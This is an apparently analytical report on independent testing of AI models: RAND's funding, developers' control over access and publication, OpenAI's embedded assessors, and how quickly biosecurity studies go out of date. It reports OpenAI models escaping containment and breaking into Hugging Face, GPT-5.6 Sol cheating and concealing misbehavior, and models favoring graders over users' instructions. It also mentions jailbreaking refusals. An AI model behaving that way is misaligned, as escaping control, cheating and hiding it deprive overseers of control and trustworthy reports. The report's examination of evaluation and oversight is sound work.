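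Funding's influence on the choice of questions is easier to see. Open Philanthropy lists its grants to RAND under potential risks from advanced AI, and RAND's best-known AI tests concern biology, one of the few areas where misuse could kill enormous numbers of people. RAND has published much less about whether chatbots help fraudsters. Donors worried about catastrophe are entitled to fund research on it, and other organizations can study fraud.

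A funder's priorities can also influence the choice of method. The new money for Canary could pay for the sixty-team study several times over, but a donor who wants every new model tested before release will prefer automated tests that RAND can repeat quickly.

### Federal money and developers' fees

Replacing philanthropy with federal money would not remove the problem. A federal sponsor chooses its center's questions directly and can stop paying when a subject becomes embarrassing. According to a footnote in Cruz's letter, the Biden administration froze millions of dollars for misinformation research contracts in the summer of 2022, after a public outcry over a planned Disinformation Governance Board. The Department of Homeland Security had awarded RAND contracts on misinformation in September 2021 and June 2022, although it is unclear whether the freeze affected them. Matheny has credited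 career civil servants with protecting RAND's sponsored research from political changes, but in this case the administration froze funding for research on a subject that its own department had chosen to study.

MITRE faced a similar threat in April 2025, when its contract to run the CVE program, the standard catalog of known software flaws, was a day from lapsing before the government extended it. Defenders around the world rely on that catalog, and a new, little-known program for testing AI models would presumably be easier to cut.

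About $334 million of RAND's revenue in fiscal 2025 came from federal agencies, nine times the total that Open Philanthropy is known to have given for emerging technology since 2023. An administration that disliked one of RAND's donor-funded findings about AI could threaten its contracts for unrelated work. Donors cannot protect RAND from that threat, which may be a stronger reason for caution than anything a donor has said.

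Developers' fees create the most direct conflict, because the company under test decides whether the evaluator gets more work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare the danger to the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial audits showing that such incentives bias findings in the client's favor. Small evaluators are especially vulnerable, since losing one large customer could close them. An evaluator's staff may also own shares in a developer where they used to work, or hope for a job there later.

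### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators, so that no company could pick a friendly one. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. They compare this to what large listed companies pay their financial auditors. A contribution at the top of that range would exceed the Audacious Project's grant for Canary.

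The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. Evaluators would have to show that they have red-teaming experience and good security. They would rotate away from a developer after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference. RAND's donor-funded side could probably qualify.

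Koivula and Tlaie's proposal would be an improvement because it would weaken a single company's hold over its evaluator. But the industry as a whole would still be paying, and all developers have some interest in hearing that their kind of product is safe. Basing contributions on capital spending is also questionable, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company could owe little while training very dangerous models. A charge on the cost of training would fit better. Since joining would be voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could stay out until a law required them to pay.

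*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Coefficient Giving published under its old name, argues that additional funders would build a more effective coalition and could support organizations that Good Ventures is not well placed to fund. Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024, across all its causes, and more than twice that in 2025. It now invites donors to contribute to funds that its staff manage. More donors would make RAND and METR less dependent on one couple's wealth, but if the new money goes through those funds, the same few people will still choose who gets it.

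### What evidence would settle it

There are far too few studies to compare results by payer and see whether funding shapes the findings. Suppose that evaluations funded by worried donors reported a danger 60% of the time and other evaluations 30% of the time. Detecting even that large a bias with 80% probability would take about 42 studies of each kind. Peppin and colleagues reviewed four human studies in late 2024.

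A direct experiment would be a quicker way to test whether funding shapes findings. Two teams with different funders, say RAND with philanthropic money and a national laboratory with federal money, could run the same protocol on the same model, with the main measure fixed in advance. The same graders could score all the plans without knowing which team they came from. If the two teams reached similar numbers but described them very differently, the influence would be in the interpretation. The teams could also exchange drafts and publish their disagreements.

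RAND could report from its own records which gifts went into the fund that paid for the red-team study, and whether Open Philanthropy's money was among them. It could also report how many evaluations it has started since 2023 and how many of those it has not published. A high proportion of unpublished null results would be worrying, and a list of donors would not reveal it. RAND's catalog of philanthropically supported work has 694 entries, enough for someone to compare with its government-sponsored reports on the same subjects and see whether the conclusions vary with the funder.

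Even if funders never influenced RAND's findings, they could still influence which topics it studies. To check this, an outsider would need to see the proposals RAND considered for its discretionary money, including those Matheny turned down. RAND could publish a list of them each year, with a sentence explaining each rejection and the dangerous details left out.

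## Who controls access to models and what may be published

A funder can influence which tests take place, but a developer can prevent a test because only it can supply an unreleased model or a copy of a commercial model that does not refuse dangerous requests. The developer often also sees the results before they are published and can ask for changes. A partner such as RAND therefore has to negotiate both what it may test and what it may report.

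### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What can an ordinary customer get from the model? | What the model knows but refuses to tell |
| Research interface | What can someone build with the model, and how reliably does it work? | The same |
| Pre-deployment access | Should the developer release the model, or fix something first? | Whether the released version behaves the same way |
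| Model without safeguards | What would an attacker gain by getting past the refusals? | How hard it is to get past them |
| Internal records and staff | Are the developer's claims about its training, monitoring and incidents true? | Anything the developer holds back |

A research interface lets a program send requests to the model directly. A tester can write the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, connect the model to other software, and ask it the same question hundreds of times. In 2023, Mouton and colleagues gave RAND's mock attackers something close to this: a custom chat interface on a protected network and a short guide to setting the standing instructions.

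The models still refused many requests, which limited what RAND could learn. One team complained that LLM A was "really hard to jailbreak," or trick into answering. The study therefore could not show what LLM A knew, which would have required a version without safeguards, like the one OpenAI gave to the biologists in its own trial. Mouton and colleagues do not say whether RAND asked for one.

Testers learn the most when they can test a model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups testing GPT-5 on biology and cybersecurity received both versions. The score without safeguards shows what an attacker could gain by defeating them, and the difference between the scores shows how much they block. SecureBio also received both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

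Some questions concern the developer more than the model, and evaluators can answer them only with the help of its internal records and staff. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, it relied on assurances that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any tools known to improve performance drastically. METR published the list of assurances and wrote that it had not verified them.

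Records of misuse would show how many users ask for help with weapons and how many get past the filters, but outsiders rarely see such records. Even the National Nuclear Security Administration could not see users' conversations when it checked Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

Records that a company selects can also mislead. By June 2026 OpenAI was telling METR about incidents inside the company. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that the model had cheated and concealed misbehavior. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company that detects and reports such behavior would probably notice something worse. That reasoning holds only if OpenAI reports serious incidents as readily as minor ones, which an evaluator cannot check if it sees only what the company sends.

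### The developer decides

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are public or ready for release. It provides more access "when the evaluations necessitate it," and OpenAI decides when they do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. SecureBio's four business days with GPT-6 Astra suggest the same.

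A developer can also decline to invite a tester back. No US law requires developers to admit outside evaluators until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, so a group that embarrasses a company has no right to test its next model. Both sides know this even when nobody makes a threat.

OpenAI's record doesn't suggest simple retaliation, though. The company chose METR for a new assessment in November 2026, five months after METR reported cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. It also chose Apollo Research, whose earlier joint work with OpenAI had shown that models in training can increasingly favor the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions. Testers' dependence may still affect smaller decisions, such as how hard they push for another week or how they word a finding.

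A legal requirement for outside evaluation would give evaluators more bargaining power, because developers would need them as much as they need developers. In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that includes a role for independent verification organizations like those in California's scheme. According to CNBC (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs told one of the sponsors that the company supported that part of the bill.

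### What needs no permission

Anyone can test a public product, pay for a research interface, or download a model whose developer has released its weights, the numbers that make it work. These testers don't need an invitation and can usually publish without approval.

Tests that try to defeat a commercial model's safeguards may break its terms of use. In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on outside evaluation. The blog Freedom to Tinker reported that many speakers wanted "safe harbors," legal and technical protections for outside evaluators. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind pointed out that software security has rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but a researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model that other companies have built into their products has no clear rule to follow. A think tank that discovered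 a reliable way to get weapons advice from such a model would immediately have to decide whom to tell and when.

Downloadable models give testers the most freedom because testers can remove the safeguards, keep a copy, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. They cannot repeat an experiment on a commercial model after its developer has changed or withdrawn it.

Relying on these sources has major drawbacks, however. Testing starts only after a model's release, too late to influence that release. The strongest commercial models may also refuse the requests that matter most, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did when RAND asked them to work on a Lassa virus protein.

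Some tests of downloadable models also need more computing power and skill than most outsiders have. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download, it retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organizations other than the large developers could have repeated that work, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review it instead. It made changes on their advice and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. A think tank with good statisticians and modest computing power could do this kind of review well, but it would have to rely on the developer's own data.

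### The names RAND left out

RAND promises "open publication of our research findings and recommendations" in the standard text on research integrity at the end of its 2024 red-team report. It largely kept that promise, publishing every team's score, a null result, and excerpts from the conversations that most troubled the researchers.

The researchers rewrote the prompts in the paper's excerpts so that readers could not copy the methods that had got past the safeguards. This protects the public and takes little away from the findings. They also withheld the names of the two models, which is harder to defend.

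Mouton and colleagues explain in a note that they left the models unnamed because they were interested in the threat from language models in general and did not want to create misconceptions about the risk or quality of any one model. But they also compared the models and concluded that the safeguards appeared to "differ significantly from one another." An official or business choosing a model in early 2024 would have wanted to know which had the weaker safeguards, and so would that model's developer. A sentence warning that only four main teams used each model would have prevented misconceptions.

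In the acknowledgments, Mouton and colleagues thank "the AI laboratories and industry partners that made secure access to the LLMs possible." Anonymity may have been a condition of that access, but they do not say so, and the reason they give for it could be the whole reason. They also do not say whether the laboratories read the report before publication.

RAND's later publications are mostly more open. Brent and McKelvey named the three models they questioned, and the two RAND studies of AI agents in 2026 named all fifteen of theirs. RAND may have changed its mind about anonymity, or it may have needed less from developers. The study of biological software used versions that anyone could buy, so no company was in a position to ask for anonymity. The practice is still uneven, since Steph Guerra did not name the open-weight models her team tested.

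The better comparison would be a RAND study that used special access and still named the models. Los Alamos has done this. Pannu and colleagues named GPT-4o while the laboratory was still testing it, and the final paper named o1.

### System cards and contracts

Readers often first learn about an outside test from a paragraph in a system card, which the developer writes. NPR found that there can be little detail about how testers reached their results. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the nonprofit research lab Transluce, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now."

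A summary can also make different kinds of evidence look alike. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had specialists try their own biological scenarios on a version without safeguards and estimate how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI reported the exercise in both system cards as part of its assessment of "novice uplift." No novices took part, so the results were expert opinions about uplift, not measurements of it.

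The evaluator's own report, such as SecureBio's on GPT-5.5, is usually a better source when one exists. The nuclear red-teaming of Claude has produced no such report.

Most testers who publish on unreleased models do so under contract. OpenAI has released excerpts from its agreements, which begin with a promise of confidentiality. One excerpt lets testers use their results in research and academic publications if three conditions hold:

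- The use is not commercial.
- The text reveals no confidential information, unless OpenAI has given written permission in advance.
- OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing before "any publication or disclosure."

OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those are sensible reasons, but the excerpts do not limit refusals to them or set a deadline for OpenAI to respond.

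The definition of confidential information matters as much as the approval clause, because it covers the outputs of any model, or version of a model, that the public cannot use on the date when the tester proposes to publish. A tester who waits for the launch can write more freely about the version on sale. A version without safeguards never goes on sale, so what a tester learns from it stays confidential until OpenAI approves its release. OpenAI therefore has the most control over the results from which the public could learn most about a model's dangerous knowledge. The clause doesn't always keep such findings secret, since SecureBio published its results from the unguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably with approval.

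Another excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows disclosures that a law or court requires. It includes no exception for a tester that wants to warn a government voluntarily about an unreleased model. OpenAI offered the excerpts as illustrations, so the full contracts may include such an exception. Outsiders can't easily check because the terms of the agreement are also confidential.

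A developer's veto over publication would distort the published record even if it were rarely used. Suppose that 20 of every 100 evaluations find a serious problem and that developers block half of those reports. Readers would see 90 reports, 10 of them describing a serious problem, and would estimate the rate at one in nine instead of one in five. If testers could announce that a developer had blocked a report, readers could correct most of the error without seeing the findings.

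METR has partly adopted this approach. At the start of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it disclosed the confidentiality agreement and said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they use internally. In that report, METR said that, except where noted, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A similar statement in RAND's 2024 report would have answered the question about anonymity.

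### Evaluators inside the companies

Several events in the second half of 2026 led developers to promise outsiders much more. In July, OpenAI's models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit to investigate, and METR took no payment.

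METR's investigators learned things that no outsider could have found by testing a public product, but OpenAI controlled how much time they had. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first got two days on site and were later invited back twice, for six days in all. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." METR worked without pay, which protected it from one conflict of interest, but it still did not have enough time.

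In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on September 12. Anthropic then announced that staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and check whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for this itself, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also said it was discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own funds.

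On September 29, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding." CNBC noted that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would have, or whom they would report to.

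In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it said were violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to admitting outside evaluators. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and the employees may have broken a legitimate rule while trying to help an evaluator. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, but such fear, if real, would damage outside assessments whatever the reason for the firings.

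OpenAI named its evaluators on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It tied the program to the accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by studying the inner workings of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some published |
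| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behavior | Six weeks, no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

No think tank or federally funded center is among OpenAI's four assessors, and none is publicly known to have a place inside Anthropic. METR, RAND's partner in Canary, comes closest. This is partly because OpenAI's assessors will study whether models misbehave on their own, not whether they help people build weapons. A federally funded center would also have to overcome the limits on working for an outside company. RAND's donor-funded side does not face those limits, and a misuse evaluator could use the same access to examine records of blocked requests.

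The access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it is not "employee-like." Transluce may see raw reasoning from a few models, transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs, and some internal tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. The rule on conversations looks especially unfortunate after the October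 dismissals, because an employee with a worry can't share it with Apollo without the company's knowledge. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen them.

The publication terms are better than those in the earlier contract excerpts. According to thezvi, who quotes them at length, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI against rumor, but the most useful things employees know may be the hardest for Apollo to establish independently.

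Transluce has editorial control over its report and will disclose what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but the full text will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a serious gap, because if a developer keeps a model internal due to its danger, the committee would know about the danger but the government and the public might not.

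Mother Jones concluded that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what it covered. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support that criticism. The terms also give the assessors more than pre-deployment testers usually get, and OpenAI was not legally required to offer them.

### Terms that would let a partner report bad news

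A think tank or national laboratory that negotiates with a developer could ask for terms like these, several of which already exist somewhere:

- **Access in writing.** The contract should list the model versions, including one without safeguards, as well as the time, computing power and records that the tester will get. If the developer later refuses something on the list, it should give its reason in writing.
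- **A deadline for review.** The developer could have 30 days, for example, to ask for the removal of trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. After that the tester could publish without approval. Disputes over a removal could go to an arbitrator whom both sides accept.
- **Full identification.** Every report should name the model and version, and say who paid for the work.
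- **The right to describe what is missing.** Apollo, METR and Transluce already do this in some form. It should also apply when the developer blocks an entire report.
- **The right to warn.** A tester that finds a serious danger should be free to tell a named government office at once, even if the model is unreleased. CAISI and UK AISI are the obvious choices, and both already handle such information.
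- **Protection for employees.** The developer should promise not to punish staff who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith.
- **Rules for ending the work.** The developer should give notice and a reason, which the tester may publish.

A federally funded center would need its sponsor's agreement too, since a sponsor can block publication even when the developer doesn't object.

If a partner could get only one of these terms, it should be the deadline, because most of the others mean little if the developer can delay a report indefinitely. A small evaluator may not be able to insist on it. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in late 2026, and its work depends heavily on access to unreleased models. RAND depends little on company money and could keep testing public and downloadable models if negotiations failed, so it can refuse bad terms. It was in much the same position in 2024,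 when it published a report on two models without naming them.

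## Whether studies can keep up with new models

Developers keep releasing models while a partner such as RAND negotiates terms, recruits people and reviews drafts. By the time a careful study is published, most users may have stopped using the models it tested.

### Five studies and their dates

| Study | Models | Data collected | Results published | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, red-team study | Two unnamed models of summer 2023 | August and September 2023 | Interim report October 16, 2023; final report January 25, 2024 | None that had overtaken GPT-4 |
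| Romero-Severson and colleagues, insulin task | o1 | By July 2025 | December 2025 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory trial | Three developers' models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | June 26 to August 22, 2025 | February 18, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| RAND, DNA design | Eight models, up to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 or after, for the newest models | February 3, 2026 | GPT-5.2 |
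| Lee and colleagues, biological software | Seven models released February to April 2026 | Spring 2026 | June 25, 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |

RAND's red-team study tested models that are now the oldest, but it was probably the least outdated study when it came out. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. It lost the lead in February 2024, the month after RAND published its final report. RAND did not say whether GPT-4 was one of the two models it tested.

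RAND's benchmark report of August 6, 2026 does not fit the table because Ellison and colleagues compared several generations of models. A newer model adds a generation to that comparison without changing which questions the older models had mastered.

The lead on Epoch's index has since changed 17 times. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, which is how long RAND gave its teams just to write their plans. RAND's automated tests were not much quicker. Its DNA study came out about ten weeks after the newest model it tested was released, even though it had no human participants.

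A new leading model can be only slightly better than the last, so it also helps to measure how fast abilities grow. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Active Site's laboratory trial came out 180 days after its last session, during which time horizons would have grown about fourfold at METR's rate and about 2.7-fold at UK AISI's. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so these figures are only a rough guide to biology.

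Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The laboratory trial took longer than that to publish, so by the time it came out, people could probably download a model roughly as capable overall as the ones it had tested and remove the safeguards.

The federal framework for cyber risks gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its first limited release. Neither RAND's planning period nor the eight weeks of laboratory sessions at Active Site would fit in that time, even if every participant were ready on the first day.

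### Where the time goes

RAND's report quotes conversations from August 16 to September 22, 2023. It came out 18 weeks after the last of them, so the seven weeks of planning took up less than half of the project.

A study must first recruit its participants. Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston for people who could attend a four-hour session every weekday for eight weeks and had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An ethics board had to approve the protocol, and everyone needed biosafety training before starting. RAND avoided much of this by using its own researchers and Gryphon Scientific's, but they had other work. Mouton and colleagues reported that differing deadlines and commitments contributed to differences among the teams' plans.

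Security also takes time. RAND needed a protected network, a custom chat interface and the developers' agreement to provide access. Active Site had to keep AI away from its control group, which has become harder now that search engines show AI summaries. It blocked AI tools on each device and on the network, along with email and messaging apps, and kept the two groups in separate rooms.

The number of hours participants must work seems fixed, but how many weeks a study takes depends partly on scheduling. RAND capped each person's effort at 80 hours, which is two weeks of full-time work, spread over seven weeks. Teams with no other duties could have finished in less than a third of the time. Laboratory work is harder to speed up. Active Site's 39 sessions come to 156 hours, about four full-time weeks, but cells grow at their own pace no matter how many hours a novice is available. The laboratory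 also ran a morning and an afternoon shift, so having participants work full days would have required twice as much space.

Scoring, analysis and review took up the rest of the time. RAND's eight adjudicators scored the plans separately and then met for two days. RAND's final report cites a newspaper article from December 30, 2023, so the researchers were still revising it less than four weeks before publication. Active Site mixed the two groups' samples so that its staff could not tell who had used a model. A three-person committee decided who had attended enough sessions to be included in a secondary analysis, and an advisory board weighed the ethical risks of publishing.

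RAND suggests two ways to shorten its studies. Letting adjudicators work separately would save more than the two days of their meeting, because eight senior people would no longer have to find the same two days free. Giving teams an outline of a plan at the start would cut participants' hours but make the attacks they devise somewhat less varied. Neither change would shorten the review.

Researchers can also save time by publishing the main result before doing more elaborate modeling. Active Site wrote its analysis code before anyone learned who had been in which group, so it could calculate the main result almost as soon as it revealed the groups. It could have published that result within weeks and left the modeling for later. It would have needed to include the confidence interval, because "no significant difference" alone would have sounded far more reassuring than the data were.

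### The interim report of October 2023

RAND published part of its study early, but it released the wrong part. On October 16, 2023, before it had finished comparing the teams, it issued an interim report that described the study's design and some of the worrying things the models had written. One model had discussed how to obtain and spread plague bacteria. In another conversation, a model wrote a cover story for buying the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

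RAND's web page, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces, called the findings preliminary and left the operational impact to future research. The next day, RAND's newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), said that models can produce "concerning outputs that could assist in planning a biological attack." It added that nobody yet knew whether this posed a new threat beyond that of information already online.

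Some press coverage gave the caveat less weight than the outputs. Impakter opened its article by saying that AI could help carry out a biological attack, as RAND's researchers "show in their new report." Fast Company Middle East acknowledged that a model was unlikely to give step-by-step instructions, but wrote that it could fill gaps in an attacker's knowledge and "that could be all the help they need." The unfinished comparison was meant to test whether that was true.

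Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that RAND's report oversimplified what it takes to make a biological weapon, according to DailyAI. He conceded that a chatbot might save someone a little time over a search engine, but asked whether that person could do the laboratory work. His point was fair but did not apply to RAND's comparison, which concerned planning.

The final report quoted conversations on the same subjects, two of them from mid-August. This time Mouton and colleagues could compare them with the teams' scores, and they pointed out that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes similar material on plague and botulism. Readers had gone three months without that context. Two weeks into that period, on October 30, President Biden signed the executive order that required developers to test for biological risks. Nothing shows that the interim report influenced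 the order, but anyone who looked for RAND's evidence that week would have found the outputs without any comparison.

The correction then went too far. RAND's newsletter of January 25, 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, said that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack." It also drew a conclusion about "today's LLMs" from tests of models from the previous summer. DailyAI headed part of its article "We're OK for now." On the Effective Altruism Forum, the post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* shared the new result partly to correct earlier claims that its author had passed on. Within about three months, readers had gone from a frightening account of the models to a reassuring one, though twelve plans were not enough evidence for either.

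RAND was right to publish its method early. Others could criticize the design while it could still change, and it was harder for the researchers to alter the method quietly after seeing the scores. But RAND could have held back its conversations with the models until it had the comparison with the control group. A think tank under pressure to be quick should therefore publish its design at the start, but wait to publish what the models said until it can also report the control group's results.

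### What a slow study is still good for

A finding of harm stays useful for longer than a finding of no harm. If a trial shows that the models of one summer help novices, later models will probably help them at least as much, provided that people can get at the same abilities, so the result remains useful for years as a lower bound. A reassuring result does not show that later models are safe. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this when they called the durability of their own finding an open question.

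The bound applies more to a model's abilities than to what its customers can obtain, because a developer can tighten the safeguards on the next version. Active Site ran its trial with the developers' safety classifiers off, so its estimate suits a bound on abilities. Hong and colleagues warned that it is not an estimate of the worst case, because their novices were not skilled users and had none of the newer products that connect a model to biological databases and laboratory software.

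Parts of the same study can also go out of date at different speeds. Active Site's DNA assembly result partly reflects the kinds of errors that the newest models in RAND's DNA study had largely stopped making. Keeping cells alive takes clean technique and a practiced eye, and better chatbots may improve these skills only slowly. An official reading the trial today should therefore trust its cell culture result more than its DNA assembly result.

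Slow studies also show how far quicker methods can be trusted. In a companion survey done before the results were in, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated that 12% of novices without a model and 27% of those with one would finish the trial's core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% without a model and 5.2% with one. A survey takes far less time than a trial, but officials relying on this one would have concluded that models more than double a novice's chances.

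When the trial began, models already beat experts on several biology benchmarks, but the trial found at most a modest benefit. One trial gives only one data point on how benchmark scores relate to help for a real person. Evaluators need at least one more, with clearly stronger models, before they can begin to estimate how much a given rise in scores helps. This is a good reason to repeat the trial, as Active Site has urged, even though each repeat will also be out of date by the time it is published.

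### How long one result lasts

The useful life of a reassuring result depends on how much progress a reader will tolerate, how fast progress is, and how long publication takes. If *k* is the number of doublings in task length that the reader accepts, *D* the doubling time and *L* the delay between the last data and publication, then the time left at publication is

*kD* − *L*.

Suppose an official stops relying on the laboratory trial once models can handle tasks four times as long as they could when the trial ended. Task length has then doubled twice, so *k* is 2. The delay was 180 days.

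| Doubling time | Result expires | Time left at publication | Time left if published in 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR) | 178 days after the last session | None, by 2 days | 122 days |
| 128 days (UK AISI) | 256 days after the last session | 76 days | 200 days |

By METR's estimate, the result went out of date on February 16, 2026, two days before it was published. By UK AISI's estimate, it stayed current until early May. If it had been published within eight weeks, officials would have had about four months to use it by METR's estimate and more than six by UK AISI's.

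These dates make the study look slightly more current than it was, because most of its participants' work relied on models already on sale when it began. The arithmetic also uses software tasks to measure progress in biology, which probably makes the hands-on results look more outdated than they are. The official's choice of two doublings matters as much as any other factor. Someone willing to accept three would have had between three and seven months from the actual publication date.

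The evaluator controls only the delay. Shortening it by four months keeps a study useful for four more months, however fast models improve, and costs much less than recruiting more participants.

### Control groups and participant pools

Control groups don't use a model, so in principle evaluators could reuse their results when testing newer models. Active Site could recruit 77 people to work with a 2026 model and compare them with the 76 who had only the internet in 2025, which would halve the number of people it needs to recruit.

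Comparing a new model's users with an internet-only group from an earlier study would work only if everything apart from the model stayed the same. Random assignment would no longer make the groups comparable, because they would come from different years. The internet changes over time, and so do people's habits of using AI before they join a study. If such changes had raised the internet-only success rate on cell culture from 55% to 65%, evaluators using the old rate would overstate the new model's benefit by ten percentage points.

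A small new control group is a weak safeguard. With 25 people in it, evaluators would have a good chance of noticing a change in the internet-only rate only if it were around 30 points. Old control groups are therefore best for detecting very large effects, where a few points of drift would not change the conclusion.

Testing several models at the same time against one shared control group is safer. Testing three models this way takes four groups, instead of six if each is tested separately. RAND did this with two models, and its study also shows the risk, since a single weak control team made both models look better. The shared control group should be larger than the others.

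An institute could save time before a study starts by keeping a standing pool of participants who have passed the eligibility checks, agreed to the security rules and set aside particular weeks. It could also ask the ethics board to approve a general protocol in advance, so that a new model would require only a short amendment.

Someone who has spent 156 hours in a laboratory is no longer a novice, so each novice could take part only once and the pool would need constant replacement. Mock attackers would also be hard to reuse, because they would remember the scenarios and learn from their earlier mistakes. RAND could write new scenarios, but then it could not easily compare scores from one year to the next. Pools seem best suited to graders, who can judge plans year after year and benefit from knowing the scale.

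Evaluators can also let the model change during the trial. Active Site gave its participants GPT-5 when it came out on August 7, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, for the last five of the 39 sessions. This kept the trial closer to what people outside it were using, but the result describes a mixture of models, and the data cannot show whether GPT-5 alone would have done better.

### Benchmarks tied to human trials

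Evaluators can get an answer from a benchmark on the day a model is released, if they know what its scores mean for people. Some benchmarks already compare models with people, but ABC-Bench, the subject of SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, compares them with trained experts rather than novices.

Evaluators could use Active Site's trial to build a quick test of new models that is more closely linked to human results. In the trial's DNA task, participants received 17 DNA fragments, two target designs and an inventory that included irrelevant supplies, and they had to pick the right items. Because the right answers are known, evaluators could give a new model the same choice, phrased as the novices phrased it in their chat logs, and score it within hours. The trial already provides human results for comparison, with people who had a model choosing correct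 materials at about the same rate as people without one.

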